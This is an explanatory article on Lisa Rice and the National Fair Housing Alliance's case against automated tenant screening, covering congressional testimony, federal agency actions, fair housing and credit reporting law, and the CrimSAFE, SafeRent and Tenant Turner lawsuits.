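# Lisa Rice on algorithmic tenant screening and rental housing discrimination

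## Lisa Rice's case against automated tenant screening

Lisa Rice is president and chief executive of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organization that fights housing and lending discrimination. Many US landlords screen prospective tenants through companies whose software searches applicants' records and rates what it finds. Rice argues that this software can carry past discrimination into current rental decisions. She says it often relies on faulty records and gives applicants no explanation they could contest.

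NFHA has worked on automated systems since its founding in 1988, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Housing*, Rice's testimony to a Senate housing subcommittee on January 31, 2024. It first challenged the scoring and pricing models of lenders and insurers, and reached settlements with Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate. A later case against Facebook, over software that controlled who saw housing advertisements, led NFHA to set up a team of researchers and engineers under the data scientist Michael Akinwumi. Rice, Akinwumi and their colleague Snigdha Sharma published a method for auditing housing and lending algorithms in 2022.

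### How a screening runs

The applicant gives the landlord a name, date of birth, past addresses and income details, and often pays a fee for the check. The landlord passes the details to a screening company, which searches court and credit databases. The tenant screening report typically combines eviction filings, criminal records and credit history, according to *What States Can Do to Regulate Tenant Screening* (2025), a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. An eviction filing is a landlord's court case to remove a tenant, and it leaves a record even if the court dismisses it.

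The company must then match records to a person. Court records often lack a unique identifier such as a Social Security number, so the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. Matching on the name alone can attach a stranger's eviction or conviction to an applicant with a common name, but requiring every detail to agree will miss records that belong to the applicant. NCLC lists wrong-person matches among the systemic errors in these reports, along with incomplete or misleading entries and records that a court has sealed or expunged.

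The software then applies the landlord's criteria or the company's own model and produces a screening score, which may be a number or a recommendation to accept or decline. The landlord makes the final decision but may see only the score. A landlord who sees only the score cannot tell that a case was dismissed or that the birth date on a conviction is wrong.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition allied with NFHA, concentrates on this last stage. The coalition argues in *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) that the software cannot weigh a person's circumstances, and so worsens an existing problem with blanket policies, such as refusing everyone who has an eviction or criminal record. Rice's objections start earlier, with the data and the design of the models.

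### Rice's objections

Rice raised three concerns with the Senate subcommittee and expanded on them before the House Financial Services Committee on July 23, 2024. Her House testimony, *AI Innovation Explored* (Rice, 2024), began with the concern that developers may build a screening model on erroneous data without the renter or the landlord learning of it. Bad data used to develop a model can distort the scores of everyone the model rates, while a bad entry in one applicant's file harms that applicant even if the model is sound. Rice described the first kind of error, but the evidence she cited next, a 2022 market report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), mostly concerns the second. The bureau found that screening reports relied on outdated and erroneous records and that tenants had no useful way to get errors corrected.

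Her second objection is secrecy. Screening companies do not disclose how they design and test their algorithms, what data they use, or how well the scores predict anything. Rice called the typical algorithm a "hidden box" that leaves consumers no way to challenge a decision. Citing the CFPB report again, she added that nobody had independently verified the predictive value of screening reports, and that the reports left out a renter's history of paying rent. This is probably her most damaging point, because it casts doubt on whether the product does what landlords pay for. Verification would be difficult even for a willing company, because a landlord never finds out how a rejected applicant would have paid.

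The third objection, that companies manage the risks of these systems poorly, has the least evidence. Rice supported it with a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. That case shows that a large company can deploy such a tool carelessly, but it is not evidence about tenant screening companies.

Rice also cited several lawsuits, including one decided in the screening company's favor, and NFHA's 2023 comments to the FTC and CFPB on the unequal effects of criminal, credit and eviction records. She spoke favorably of new screening guidance from the US housing department (HUD). She expected concerns about screening to affect nearly all of the more than 100 million US renters, who are disproportionately Black and Latino.

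Rice argues that accurate records can also do harm, because they preserve the effects of earlier discrimination. She begins with the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that in the 1930s made race a measure of lending risk, a practice known as redlining. She told both committees that mainstream banks are still concentrated in mostly White areas. Payday and subprime lenders cluster in communities of color, and they often do not report on-time payments to the credit bureaus, so a person can repay every loan without building a credit history. By her figure, roughly a third of Black and Latino people have no credit score. A model built on the bureaus' files will miss the evidence that these people pay their debts.

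Rice developed this argument for lending, insurance and home valuation. It also applies to the credit portion of a tenant screening report, which draws on the same files, but extending it to eviction and criminal records requires separate evidence. The closest example in her testimony is a model that considers a mortgage applicant's arrest record. She argued that police arrest people of color disproportionately and that an arrest does not predict default.

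### What counts as AI, and what Rice hopes for from it

Rice uses "AI" broadly in these arguments. The NFHA definition she gave to both committees covers any computerized mechanism that does at least one of three things: find patterns in data; use data, logic or "established rules" to explore, diagnose, predict or recommend; or produce new patterns from the same materials.

The definition covers very simple software because one function is enough and "established rules" qualify. A program that declines every applicant with an eviction filing from the past seven years learns nothing from data, but NFHA would call it AI because it makes a recommendation from an established rule. Rice told the Senate subcommittee that the definition was deliberately broad so that existing automated systems would not be overlooked. She noted that the company now called FICO had a rule-based credit scoring system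 two years after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where the term "artificial intelligence" came into use.

Rice's broad definition of AI prevents a company from escaping scrutiny by calling its product a filter. However, her objections do not apply equally to everything the definition covers. A one-line filter has no training data that could be wrong, and its workings are hidden only if the company or the landlord keeps the rule secret. Faulty records in an applicant's file can be a problem for both simple and complex products.

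Rice does not want landlords and lenders to give up AI. She told the House committee that the risks "are not insurmountable" and asked for legislation requiring regular bias audits, explanations in accessible language, a search for less discriminatory alternatives, and human options for people whom the technology fails. She favors having lenders add rent payments and cash flow to their models, which helps applicants with little credit history, and having fair housing groups use AI to scan online listings for discriminatory wording. She also described how developers can correct unrepresentative data before training a model, build fairness constraints into the training, or adjust the thresholds afterwards. In its case against Prudential, NFHA alleged that the insurer's scoring model raised premiums for Black homeowners, and NFHA's expert devised a version with a less discriminatory outcome.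 Rice offered no equivalent demonstration for a tenant screening model. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has also concluded that rental technology, including tenant screening, brings both benefits and risks.

### Her statements in 2025 and 2026

On December 10, 2025, Rice gave a keynote at the World Summit AI conference in Doha, Qatar. According to NFHA's summary (2025), she returned to her themes from 2024: structural bias often taints data, algorithms that people assume are neutral can replicate or intensify discrimination, and technology makes bias easier to spread and harder to detect. Her example was credit scoring, where 19 percent of Americans are invisible to the system or cannot be scored. The summary does not mention tenant screening.

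Her public remarks in 2026 were also general. When an NFHA symposium opened in March, she said in a statement released by NFHA (2026) that for millions of people "AI now determines what opportunities are available". According to NFHA's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the programme paired her with an executive of Cotality, the property-data company formerly named CoreLogic, to discuss how technology companies and civil rights groups could widen access to housing. CoreLogic's rental subsidiary was the defendant in one of the lawsuits she had described to the House committee, so she was evidently willing to work with the industry as well as criticize it. In October, NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), which lists Rice among its authors, recommended protecting civil rights in housing-related AI and automated systems.

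None of this is a change of position on screening. NFHA's papers, which represent the organization's position and not Rice's personal views, have become more specific. In principles dated July 13, 2026, NFHA (2026) called for independent audits before deployment and legal liability for every party, from the developer to the user. It also called for a right to refuse AI processing without losing the service or paying more. Rice had told the House committee two years earlier that opting out must not lead to exclusion.

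The larger shift is in who should enforce the rules. In 2024 Rice urged federal agencies to issue guidance and bring more cases. In an August 14, 2026 letter to Representative Maxine Waters, NFHA (2026) described "unprecedented rollbacks" at those agencies and asked Congress to protect the role of states, private lawsuits and local fair housing groups.

### The law on discrimination and on accuracy

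Two federal laws matter most to a rejected applicant. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability or family status. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs the accuracy of consumer reports, which include tenant screening reports.

A person can prove a violation of the Fair Housing Act by showing disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Rice gave the example of a model that uses race as a variable, and noted that the plaintiff need not show prejudice or ill will. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Most disputes over screening software involve disparate impact, because companies have much more reason to put eviction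 records into a model than race.

HUD set out a three-step test for disparate impact in a 2013 rule. Lawyers call the test "burden-shifting" because the burden of proof moves from one side to the other. Suppose a landlord's software declines anyone with an eviction filing from the past seven years, whatever the recorded outcome of the case. The figures below are invented.

1. The plaintiff must prove that the practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. If 20 percent of the landlord's Black applicants and 8 percent of the White applicants have such a filing, the rule excludes Black applicants at two and a half times the rate.
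2. The landlord must then prove that the rule is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Collecting the rent is such an interest. The landlord still needs evidence that the rule serves it, and a filing that a court dismissed may say little about whether a tenant pays. Without that evidence the landlord loses.
3. If the landlord succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest. One candidate is to count only judgments for unpaid rent from the past three years. If that excludes 9 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of White applicants, and tenants pay as reliably as before, the landlord has no good ground for keeping the old rule.

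In her summary for Congress, Rice described the second step as asking whether a policy advances a legitimate interest. HUD's 2013 rule is stricter for defendants because it requires the landlord to prove necessity. The secrecy she complained about makes every step harder. A plaintiff who does not know which records a score depends on will struggle to show what caused the disparity or to propose a substitute, and a landlord who has never seen the model will struggle to defend it.

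The Supreme Court confirmed in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas nonprofit had accused the state of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas and too few in White suburbs. The Court also set limits on such claims. The plaintiff must identify a policy of the defendant and show that it causes the statistical disparity; the disparity alone is not enough. *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, describes these limits as "safeguards" against abusive cases.

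The decision also matters because it rests on the statute rather than HUD's rule. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), a legal news site, reported that in January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal the rule and leave the standard to the courts. Repeal would remove the agency's three-step test from the regulations, but it could not by itself overturn the Court's reading of the Act.

The FCRA addresses a different problem, inaccurate reports. It requires screening companies to follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. If an applicant disputes an entry, the company must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. A landlord who rejects an applicant or asks for a larger deposit because of a report must tell the applicant so, name the company that supplied the report, and explain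 the applicant's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors.

These duties help an applicant whose file contains a stranger's conviction, but they do little for one whose file is correct and whose score is low because the model is badly designed. The FCRA also does not give renters a general right to know a landlord's specific reasons for denying them. A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors to state their principal reasons for a denial, and in its August 2026 letter NFHA asked for a comparable duty for housing systems outside that law. The landlord does not have to hold the apartment while the company investigates a dispute, so an applicant can lose the apartment even if the dispute succeeds.

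## The 2023 comments to the FTC and CFPB on records and scores

A year before Rice testified, NFHA raised its objections with the agencies that enforce the FCRA. On February 28, 2023, the FTC and CFPB issued a joint request for information on tenant screening, following a White House paper on renters' rights the month before. The request had nearly 100 questions over ten pages, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's *FTC and CFPB Investigating Background Screening Issues Affecting Rental Housing Tenants*.

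The FTC's announcement listed the request's main subjects: how landlords use criminal and eviction records, how errors in those records affect decisions, whether rejected applicants learn which information counted against them, application fees, and the use of algorithms and AI. The agencies intended to use the answers to inform enforcement and policy, but the request proposed no rule. The National Association of Realtors' *NAR Feedback on Tenant Screening RFI* describes such requests as information-gathering tools.

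NFHA replied on May 30, 2023, in comment FTC-2023-0024-0585, which Rice summarized in both of her 2024 testimonies. By Rice's account, NFHA cited research to argue that screening for criminal, credit and eviction history disproportionately harms people of color, immigrants, voucher recipients and renters with disabilities. NFHA also warned that landlords increasingly rely on algorithmic models that may perpetuate bias and make a denial harder to understand.

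Several allied groups also filed comments. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made a broader claim in its *Comments to FTC and CFPB on Tenant Screening* (2023), calling all three kinds of record unreliable as screening criteria. Unreliability is a separate charge from unequal effect. Under the Fair Housing Act, a landlord could defend using an accurate record that predicts missed rent even if it excludes one group more than another, but that defense fails if the record predicts nothing.

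The industry disputed the charge of unreliability. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), the trade group for companies that compile consumer reports, filed a comment, as did associations of apartment owners, home builders and background screeners. Owners of subsidized housing also commented through the National Leased Housing Association, whose *Tenant Screening, P235400* (2023) was a joint letter on behalf of thousands of providers of affordable apartments.

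### Eviction filings

An eviction record begins with a landlord's accusation. Courts differ on the grounds a landlord may use and on whether the first filing must state them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Purported Problems with Tenant Background Checks* (2022), which summarizes the CFPB's market report. An entry that reads only "eviction, 2022" might refer to months of unpaid rent or a lease dispute. Many eviction cases end in dismissal or a ruling for the tenant.

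The best figure on the quality of these records comes from a study the CFPB cited, which examined 3.6 million eviction court records and classed 22 percent of state eviction cases as "ambiguous or false". That figure combines records that misstate a tenant's history with records that don't show clearly how the case ended. The study covered court records, so 22 percent is not the error rate of screening reports. That rate could be lower if screening companies look up missing dispositions before selling a report, or higher if they add errors of their own.

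Screening companies often buy records from outside vendors instead of getting them from the courts, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. A vendor's copy can go out of date when a judge dismisses a case or seals the file. By late 2022, California, Oregon, Florida, Massachusetts, Connecticut and Ohio had passed or considered laws to seal or expunge some eviction records, but sealing the court's file does not remove a copy that a vendor has made. The CFPB also reported many examples of reports that appeared to include evictions more than seven years old, which the FCRA prohibits.

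*CFPB highlights tenant background check problems* (2022), the law firm Orrick's summary of the CFPB's research on consumers, notes that an eviction record was highly likely to lead to an outright denial. That finding comes from renters who had complained of inaccurate or misleading entries, so it does not measure how all landlords behave.

In its *Response to Tenant Screening RFI* (2023), the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA) defended the use of eviction records, writing that eviction and credit information gives insight into whether people will be able and willing to meet their lease obligations, including paying in full and on time and taking care of the property. This argument is reasonable for a court judgment over unpaid rent, which documents the behavior a landlord is worried about, but much weaker for a filing that a judge dismissed.

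### Criminal records

Two months later, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) wrote about criminal records at greater length in a letter to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The letter, *Request for Input Regarding Tenant Protections for Enterprise-Backed Multifamily Properties* (2023), calls the criminal records that screening companies supply "notoriously outdated, inaccurate, and incomplete". The records often omit that a prosecutor dropped the charges or a court dismissed them. Some landlords reject applicants because of an arrest alone, without a conviction.

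An arrest with no disposition is an incomplete record, and such records affect some groups far more than others. NFHA noted that Black people account for about 27 percent of arrests but 13 percent of the US population, and attributed part of the gap to police targeting people of color more often. If so, arrest records exaggerate differences in conduct between groups, and a model that counts arrests will carry that exaggeration into its scores. NFHA also cited a TransUnion survey in which 90 percent of housing providers ran criminal checks.

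Matching records to applicants adds errors unrelated to the applicant's past. In a November 2021 advisory opinion, the CFPB said that matching records to people by name alone violates the FCRA. *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening*, by the research and advocacy group Upturn, urged the CFPB to go further and clarify that screening companies' record-matching practices fall short of the law's standard of reasonable accuracy.

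CDIA said that landlords use criminal histories and sex offender registrations to help meet their responsibility to provide safe housing. Safety is a separate goal from collecting rent, so each needs its own evidence. For either goal, the market report found limited evidence that people with criminal records, including arrests, are categorically more problematic tenants.

NFHA did not ask the housing finance agency for a complete ban. It advised landlords to avoid criminal records, and proposed a procedure for those who use them anyway:

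1. Before charging any application fee, check whether the applicant can afford the rent. Run a criminal check only on applicants who qualify, after telling them about it and explaining the criteria.
2. Count only records for which the landlord and the screening company have documented evidence of a legitimate need. In NFHA's view that excludes arrests and misdemeanors, and the criteria must account for how serious and how recent a conviction is.
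3. Before rejecting anyone, consider the circumstances of the offense, the person's later record as a tenant and any evidence of rehabilitation.

The second step would be hard for an existing scoring product to meet, because someone would have to produce evidence for each criterion rather than just claim that the overall score works.

### Credit history

Even an accurate credit record can be a poor way to judge a tenant. Lenders built credit scoring to predict whether borrowers will repay loans, and most accounts in a credit file come from banks, card issuers and other financial companies. For this reason, the CFPB concluded that credit history is a limited predictor of whether someone will pay rent.

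Rental payment history, the most relevant information, is usually missing from renters' files. The CFPB cites industry estimates that only 1.7 to 2.3 percent of US renters have any on file. For the rest, ten years of paying rent on time does not appear, though an unpaid medical or card debt may.

Rice described to Congress how discrimination can enter credit files. Lenders disproportionately steered creditworthy people of color into subprime loans with abusive terms, and these unsustainable loans led to collection actions. Applicants who are unfairly declined by one lender have to apply to others, and each application adds an inquiry that can lower their score. Families of color also have less wealth on average, so they tend to use more of their available credit, a factor that Rice said makes up 30 percent of the score. Her examples were about lending, but landlords who buy credit scores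 get the same scores.

CDIA's defense is probably strongest here, because a person with large debt payments has less money left for rent, whatever caused the debt. But a landlord could learn much of this from income and current debts, without a score that also counts inquiries and the age of accounts.

More rent reporting would help fill the gap. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, published by the law firm Troutman Pepper, suggested that the CFPB's finding could be read as endorsing it. Rent reporting would also put missed payments on file, including rent that a tenant withheld in a dispute over repairs.

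### From a dismissed case to a denial

In a hypothetical case from 2023, a landlord sues a tenant for $1,400 in unpaid rent. The tenant shows the judge a bank record of the payment, which the landlord had credited to the wrong apartment, and the judge dismisses the case five weeks after the filing. A data vendor copies the court's new cases the week the landlord sues but never collects the outcome.

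In 2026 she applies for another apartment. The screening company buys the vendor's file and correctly matches the case to her by name and former address. Its model rates applicants from 0 to 100 and subtracts 20 points for any eviction filing in the past seven years. Without the filing she would have scored 72, but she scores 52. The landlord, who set the cutoff at 60, sees only her score and the word "decline" on the screen.

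The filing was real and was matched to the right tenant. The report's only error is that it omits the disposition, and the landlord cannot detect this from the score. The tenant may not detect it either, because she knows she won the case and has little reason to suspect an error unless she asks for the report.

Suppose she does ask, and the company adds the dismissal to her file. Her score stays at 52 because the model subtracts 20 points for any filing, however the case ended. The FCRA's dispute process has corrected the record, but the denial came from the model's rule. She would need to know that rule to challenge it, so Rice's objection to secrecy matters even when a company handles disputes well.

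The CFPB described the same problems in two reports in November 2022. It warned that scores "can hide data errors" and magnify their effect. Some renters who had disputed an error found the same bad information in later reports. Many landlords also failed to give rejected applicants consistent notice of their right to dispute a report. The bureau linked the demand for scores to the growth of corporate landlords, who use centralized systems and rely on a single number instead of the fuller evaluation that smaller landlords used to make.

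One of the two reports, on consumers' experiences, drew on complaints and on focus groups with 44 renters. According to Orrick's summary, the CFPB received about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening from January 2019 through September 2022, more than 17,200 of them about incorrect information. The CFPB's press release gives lower figures of more than 24,000 and more than 16,000. By either count, about two-thirds of the complaints were about errors. Monthly complaints rose from about 300 to almost 700 over the period.

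These numbers show what goes wrong for people who complain, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate because they don't include how many reports the companies sold, and renters who never saw their reports could not complain about mistakes in them. The second study, the CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report*, uses public information about 17 companies. The bureau chose them partly because they appeared in complaints and lawsuits, and it acknowledged that they might not represent an industry with hundreds of small firms.

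The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) has since proposed a modest remedy for hidden scoring rules. Its August 2026 letter to Representative Waters, *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services*, suggested that companies publish a list of the variables their systems consider, or at least keep one for regulators to inspect. The tenant in the hypothetical case could learn from such a list that eviction filings count, but not that a dismissed filing lowers her score as much as a judgment does.

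### Do these records predict who will pay?

Rice made a stronger claim before the House committee, saying there is "no evidence" that criminal, credit and eviction records predict whether a tenant will pay the rent. This comes in the middle of her summary of NFHA's 2023 comment, but she did not expressly attribute it to the comment. The sentence does not appear in the otherwise similar passage of her Senate testimony six months earlier.

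Taken literally, the claim goes too far. The CFPB called credit history a limited predictor of paying rent, which implies that it has some predictive value. A recent judgment for unpaid rent is also some evidence about a person's ability to pay, even without a study of screening scores. NFHA itself was more careful in its July 2023 letter, where it wrote that there is "little supportable evidence" that a criminal background can predict a successful tenant. It cited earlier HUD guidance and legal scholarship in support.

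A narrower version of Rice's claim is better supported, because it rests on the lack of independent verification that she cited from the CFPB. The CFPB also described the reports' contents as largely unvalidated. CDIA's statement that the records provide "insight" could be true whether they are strongly or very weakly related to later rent payment. To show which, a company would need to compare its scores with what tenants later paid and publish the result.

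It would also have to say what its score predicts. Some companies' models estimate the chance of an eviction, while others estimate the chance of a missed payment or a lease renewal. After a missed payment, one landlord may sue within a week, while another waits three months and works out a repayment plan. A model that predicts eviction therefore partly reflects landlords' habits as well as tenants', and it may rate the first landlord's tenants as riskier even if both groups pay equally well.

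A fair test would also measure each input separately. The case for using arrests without a conviction is the weakest, since an arrest does not establish that the person did anything. The case for using dismissed eviction filings is not much better. Credit history probably has some predictive value, though the missing rental history limits it. The case for using a recent nonpayment judgment is stronger. A single score combines all of these, so even proof that the score works on average would not justify including every record.

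A shortage of evidence hurts the landlord at the second step of the burden-shifting test, so Rice's argument does not require her to prove that the records are useless.

### What the inquiry led to

Federal agencies took several steps after receiving the comments, although it is hard to say how much the comments influenced them. In October 2023 the FTC and CFPB announced a $15 million settlement with TransUnion over charges that included failing to ensure the accuracy of its tenant screening reports. In January 2024 the CFPB issued two advisory opinions on the FCRA. One, on background screening, said that companies need procedures to keep sealed and duplicate records out of reports and to include the outcome of a court case if there is one. The other concerned people's right to see their complete files. In March 2024 both agencies joined HUD and the Justice Department in publishing a guide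 for renters, according to the Consumer Data Industry Association's *Tenant screening*.

The opinion on background screening addressed the error in the hypothetical case. The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew it after sixteen months, on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) also lists the opinion on file disclosure, the 2021 opinion against name-only matching, a 2021 bulletin on rental information and a 2022 circular on investigating disputes.

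The bureau gave three reasons for the withdrawal. It would now issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced compliance burdens. It was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, because much of its work overlaps with that of other federal and state regulators. And it saw no reason to keep the documents for people who relied on them, since guidance is generally not binding. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said that in the meantime it would not prioritize action against companies that departed from the guidance.

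Some of the industry's lawyers complained in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor in 2022 that the agencies had issued critical statements and opinions without formal notice and comment, often giving no weight to the interests of those who use the reports. Their procedural point about the opinions is fair. But the withdrawal did not change the FCRA, so its accuracy duties still apply and a renter can still sue over a false match. NCLC (2025) advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

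The bureau's reliance on other regulators is harder to defend. It pointed to the states as an alternative enforcer, but one of the documents it withdrew was a 2022 interpretive rule on the FCRA's limited preemption of state laws, which explained how much room the states had to legislate.

The notice also named the FTC as an agency with overlapping authority. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), purports to override state laws against bias in AI systems. NFHA filed an objection on July 31, arguing that the FTC had relied on flawed data and lacked a legal basis for preemption, and that state fair housing laws had coexisted for decades with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

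## Three legal challenges: CrimSAFE, SafeRent and Tenant Turner

Renters and fair housing groups have also challenged screening companies directly. In her July 2024 House testimony, Rice cited cases over three products: CrimSAFE, which filters criminal records; the SafeRent Score, which rates applicants on credit and eviction history; and Tenant Turner, which controls who can book a viewing. Only the Tenant Turner case was NFHA's own. Each company could argue that a landlord, not its software, had turned the applicant away.

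### CrimSAFE

A landlord who buys CrimSAFE fills in a grid with 36 rows for types of offense and four columns that separate felonies from lesser offenses and convictions from charges. In each cell, the landlord enters how many years back a record should count, up to 99 for a conviction and seven for a charge. The software searches more than half a billion records for each applicant and reports only the matches that fit those settings. The filter can help people with old or minor records. CrimSAFE flagged 6 percent of one pool of applicants, while CoreLogic's unfiltered product flagged 14 percent, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023).

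Carmen Arroyo lived in a Connecticut building run by WinnResidential, a national property manager. In April 2016 she applied to have her son Mikhail move in because an accident had left him unable to walk or talk. The screening software, CrimSAFE, returned the message "Record(s) Found". WinnResidential had set the software to hide the details from on-site staff, so the building's manager turned him down without knowing what the record was.

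The charge was for shoplifting in Pennsylvania and dated from before the accident. Rice correctly told the House committee that the arrest was dismissed, but the charge was still pending when WinnResidential refused Arroyo's son. Pennsylvania withdrew it in April 2017, after Arroyo sent the court his medical history. WinnResidential accepted him that June, 14 months after refusing him, and paid $50,000 to settle a state discrimination complaint.

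Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a local nonprofit, sued CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, the maker of CrimSAFE, in 2018. They argued that screening by criminal history has a disparate impact on Black and Latino applicants. After a ten-day trial, the court ruled on July 20, 2023 that the company was not liable for discrimination. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to rent a home or "otherwise make unavailable or deny" it because of race. In the court's view, only WinnResidential had denied housing. WinnResidential decided which records counted, which employees saw them and whether to accept the applicant, and the report included instructions for staff to verify the records and follow their own policies. The court called CoreLogic's connection to the decision "tenuous".

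There was evidence on the other side. In a 2015 sales document, CoreLogic promised landlords that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". WinnResidential told the state's human rights commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal finding and trusted its vendor's results. The court gave more weight to CoreLogic's newer materials and to a senior executive's testimony that managers could see the full record, though nothing in the court's findings suggests that any manager looked at it before the refusal.

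The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut, upheld the result on February 20, 2026, for a different reason. The trial court had first asked whether the Act applied to CoreLogic at all, but *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) held that the Act exempts no class of defendant. A screening company can be liable, but only if the plaintiff proves that it directly caused the denial, and here WinnResidential's own choices came between the software and the refusal.

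Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have stopped landlords from screening on charges without convictions. The court answered that federal law allows the company to report charges less than seven years old. Arroyo also cited employment cases in which a biased supervisor manipulates a manager into firing someone. The court replied that WinnResidential had used its own judgment and was not a "mere conduit" for CoreLogic's policies.

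NFHA and the federal government each filed a brief supporting the appeal. The government asked the court to send the case back for reconsideration but conceded that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant, as Law360 (2023) reported. The court agreed with them that screening companies are not exempt, but still ruled against Arroyo. It also dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim, because an organization cannot gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a company.

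The FCRA claim concerned access to the file. CoreLogic told Arroyo, her son's court-appointed conservator, that she needed a power of attorney from him, which he lacked the capacity to give. The trial court held that this had prevented her from requesting the report for several months, and awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages. The Second Circuit reversed that too. Arroyo had never sent a conservatorship certificate with a visible court seal, even after the company explained that it needed one.

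### SafeRent

The second case involved the same company. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions had become SafeRent Solutions, according to NCLC's *Federal Lawsuit Alleges SafeRent Solutions Violated the Fair Housing Act, State Law* (2022). Its SafeRent Score combined an applicant's eviction history and credit history, including debts unrelated to rent. Rice testified that the score also drew on criminal records, but neither NCLC, which helped represent the plaintiffs, nor the Justice Department mentions them in describing the score. The plaintiffs said that SafeRent kept the weights secret and that landlords could not adjust them.

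Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021. Her voucher, a federal subsidy for low-income renters that is paid directly to the landlord, would have covered nearly 70 percent of the rent. The management company rejected her because of her tenant-screening score. She appealed with references showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time, but the company replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome" (Bedayn, 2024, *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*).

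Louis sued in May 2022, along with a second applicant and a nonprofit that helps voucher holders find homes. They objected that SafeRent's score counted old consumer debts and ignored the voucher, which by their figures covers more than 73 percent of the rent on average. They cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers to argue that SafeRent's score had a disparate impact by race. They also argued that it violated Massachusetts law on source of income. Their argument is strong because a guaranteed payment of most of the rent bears directly on the risk the score is supposed to measure. Credit history is still relevant, though, because the tenant owes the rest every month.

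In January 2023 the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement of interest, a brief that gives a court the government's view of the law. It explained what a plaintiff must allege to bring a disparate impact claim and rejected SafeRent's argument that the Act does not cover screening companies. The Justice Department (2023) wrote that these companies' activities fall "squarely within the statute's reach".

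On July 26, 2023, Judge Angel Kelley allowed the Fair Housing Act claims against both SafeRent and the management company to proceed. According to Orrick's *Tenant screening company subject to FHA* (2023), landlords had allegedly relied only on SafeRent's decisions, in effect letting the company decide who got housing.

SafeRent settled without admitting fault, and the court gave final approval on November 20, 2024. The company agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for class members (Pignato, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, 2025). For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores for voucher holders, or recommendations to accept or decline based on those scores. A landlord who requests a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher (Bloomberg Law, *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved*, 2024). A third party acceptable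 to the plaintiffs must validate any new score SafeRent develops.

That last term provides some of the independent checking that Rice has asked for. But the settlement lets SafeRent keep scoring applicants who don't have vouchers, and the racial gap in credit scores affects those applicants too.

### Why the two courts differed

The 2023 rulings came six days apart and seem to conflict, but the cases were at different stages. Kelley was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The Connecticut court had heard the evidence. Carroll (2024) notes in *Artificial Intolerance* that the same court had also let the CrimSAFE claims go forward in 2020. SafeRent settled before a trial could test whether landlords relied on the score alone.

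The products also differ in who set the screening criteria. CrimSAFE applied the landlord's settings, while SafeRent chose the factors and weights itself, and Louis's landlord said it could not override the result. Under the Second Circuit's approach, SafeRent would be easier to hold liable than CrimSAFE's vendor, although that court's ruling does not bind courts in Massachusetts. SafeRent could still have argued that refusing to hear appeals was the landlord's own policy.

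Awkwardly for Rice's side, a screening company can therefore reduce its legal risk by letting landlords choose more of the settings, even if they choose harsher ones.

### Tenant Turner's voucher filter

Tenant Turner is used before any background check. Property managers list homes on its website, and the software questions people who want to see one and books the viewings. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Housing Discrimination Complaint*, the manager chose questions from a list, and the software scored each person's answers from 1 to 10. People who scored 6 or higher could book a viewing, while the rest got a message that they did not qualify.

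Tenant Turner, which advertised its software as a way to "stay Fair Housing Act-compliant", let managers choose whether to accept inquiries from people with government vouchers. If a manager excluded vouchers, the software added a notice to the listing that the home was not available to tenants with one. It also blocked anyone who said they would pay with a voucher from booking a viewing. Testers with vouchers could not book even when they met the listed minimum income.

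The rule was simple and appeared on the listing, so Rice's objections to faulty data and hidden models hardly apply. The landlord chose the rule, as with CrimSAFE, but the software could turn someone away without an employee reviewing the case.

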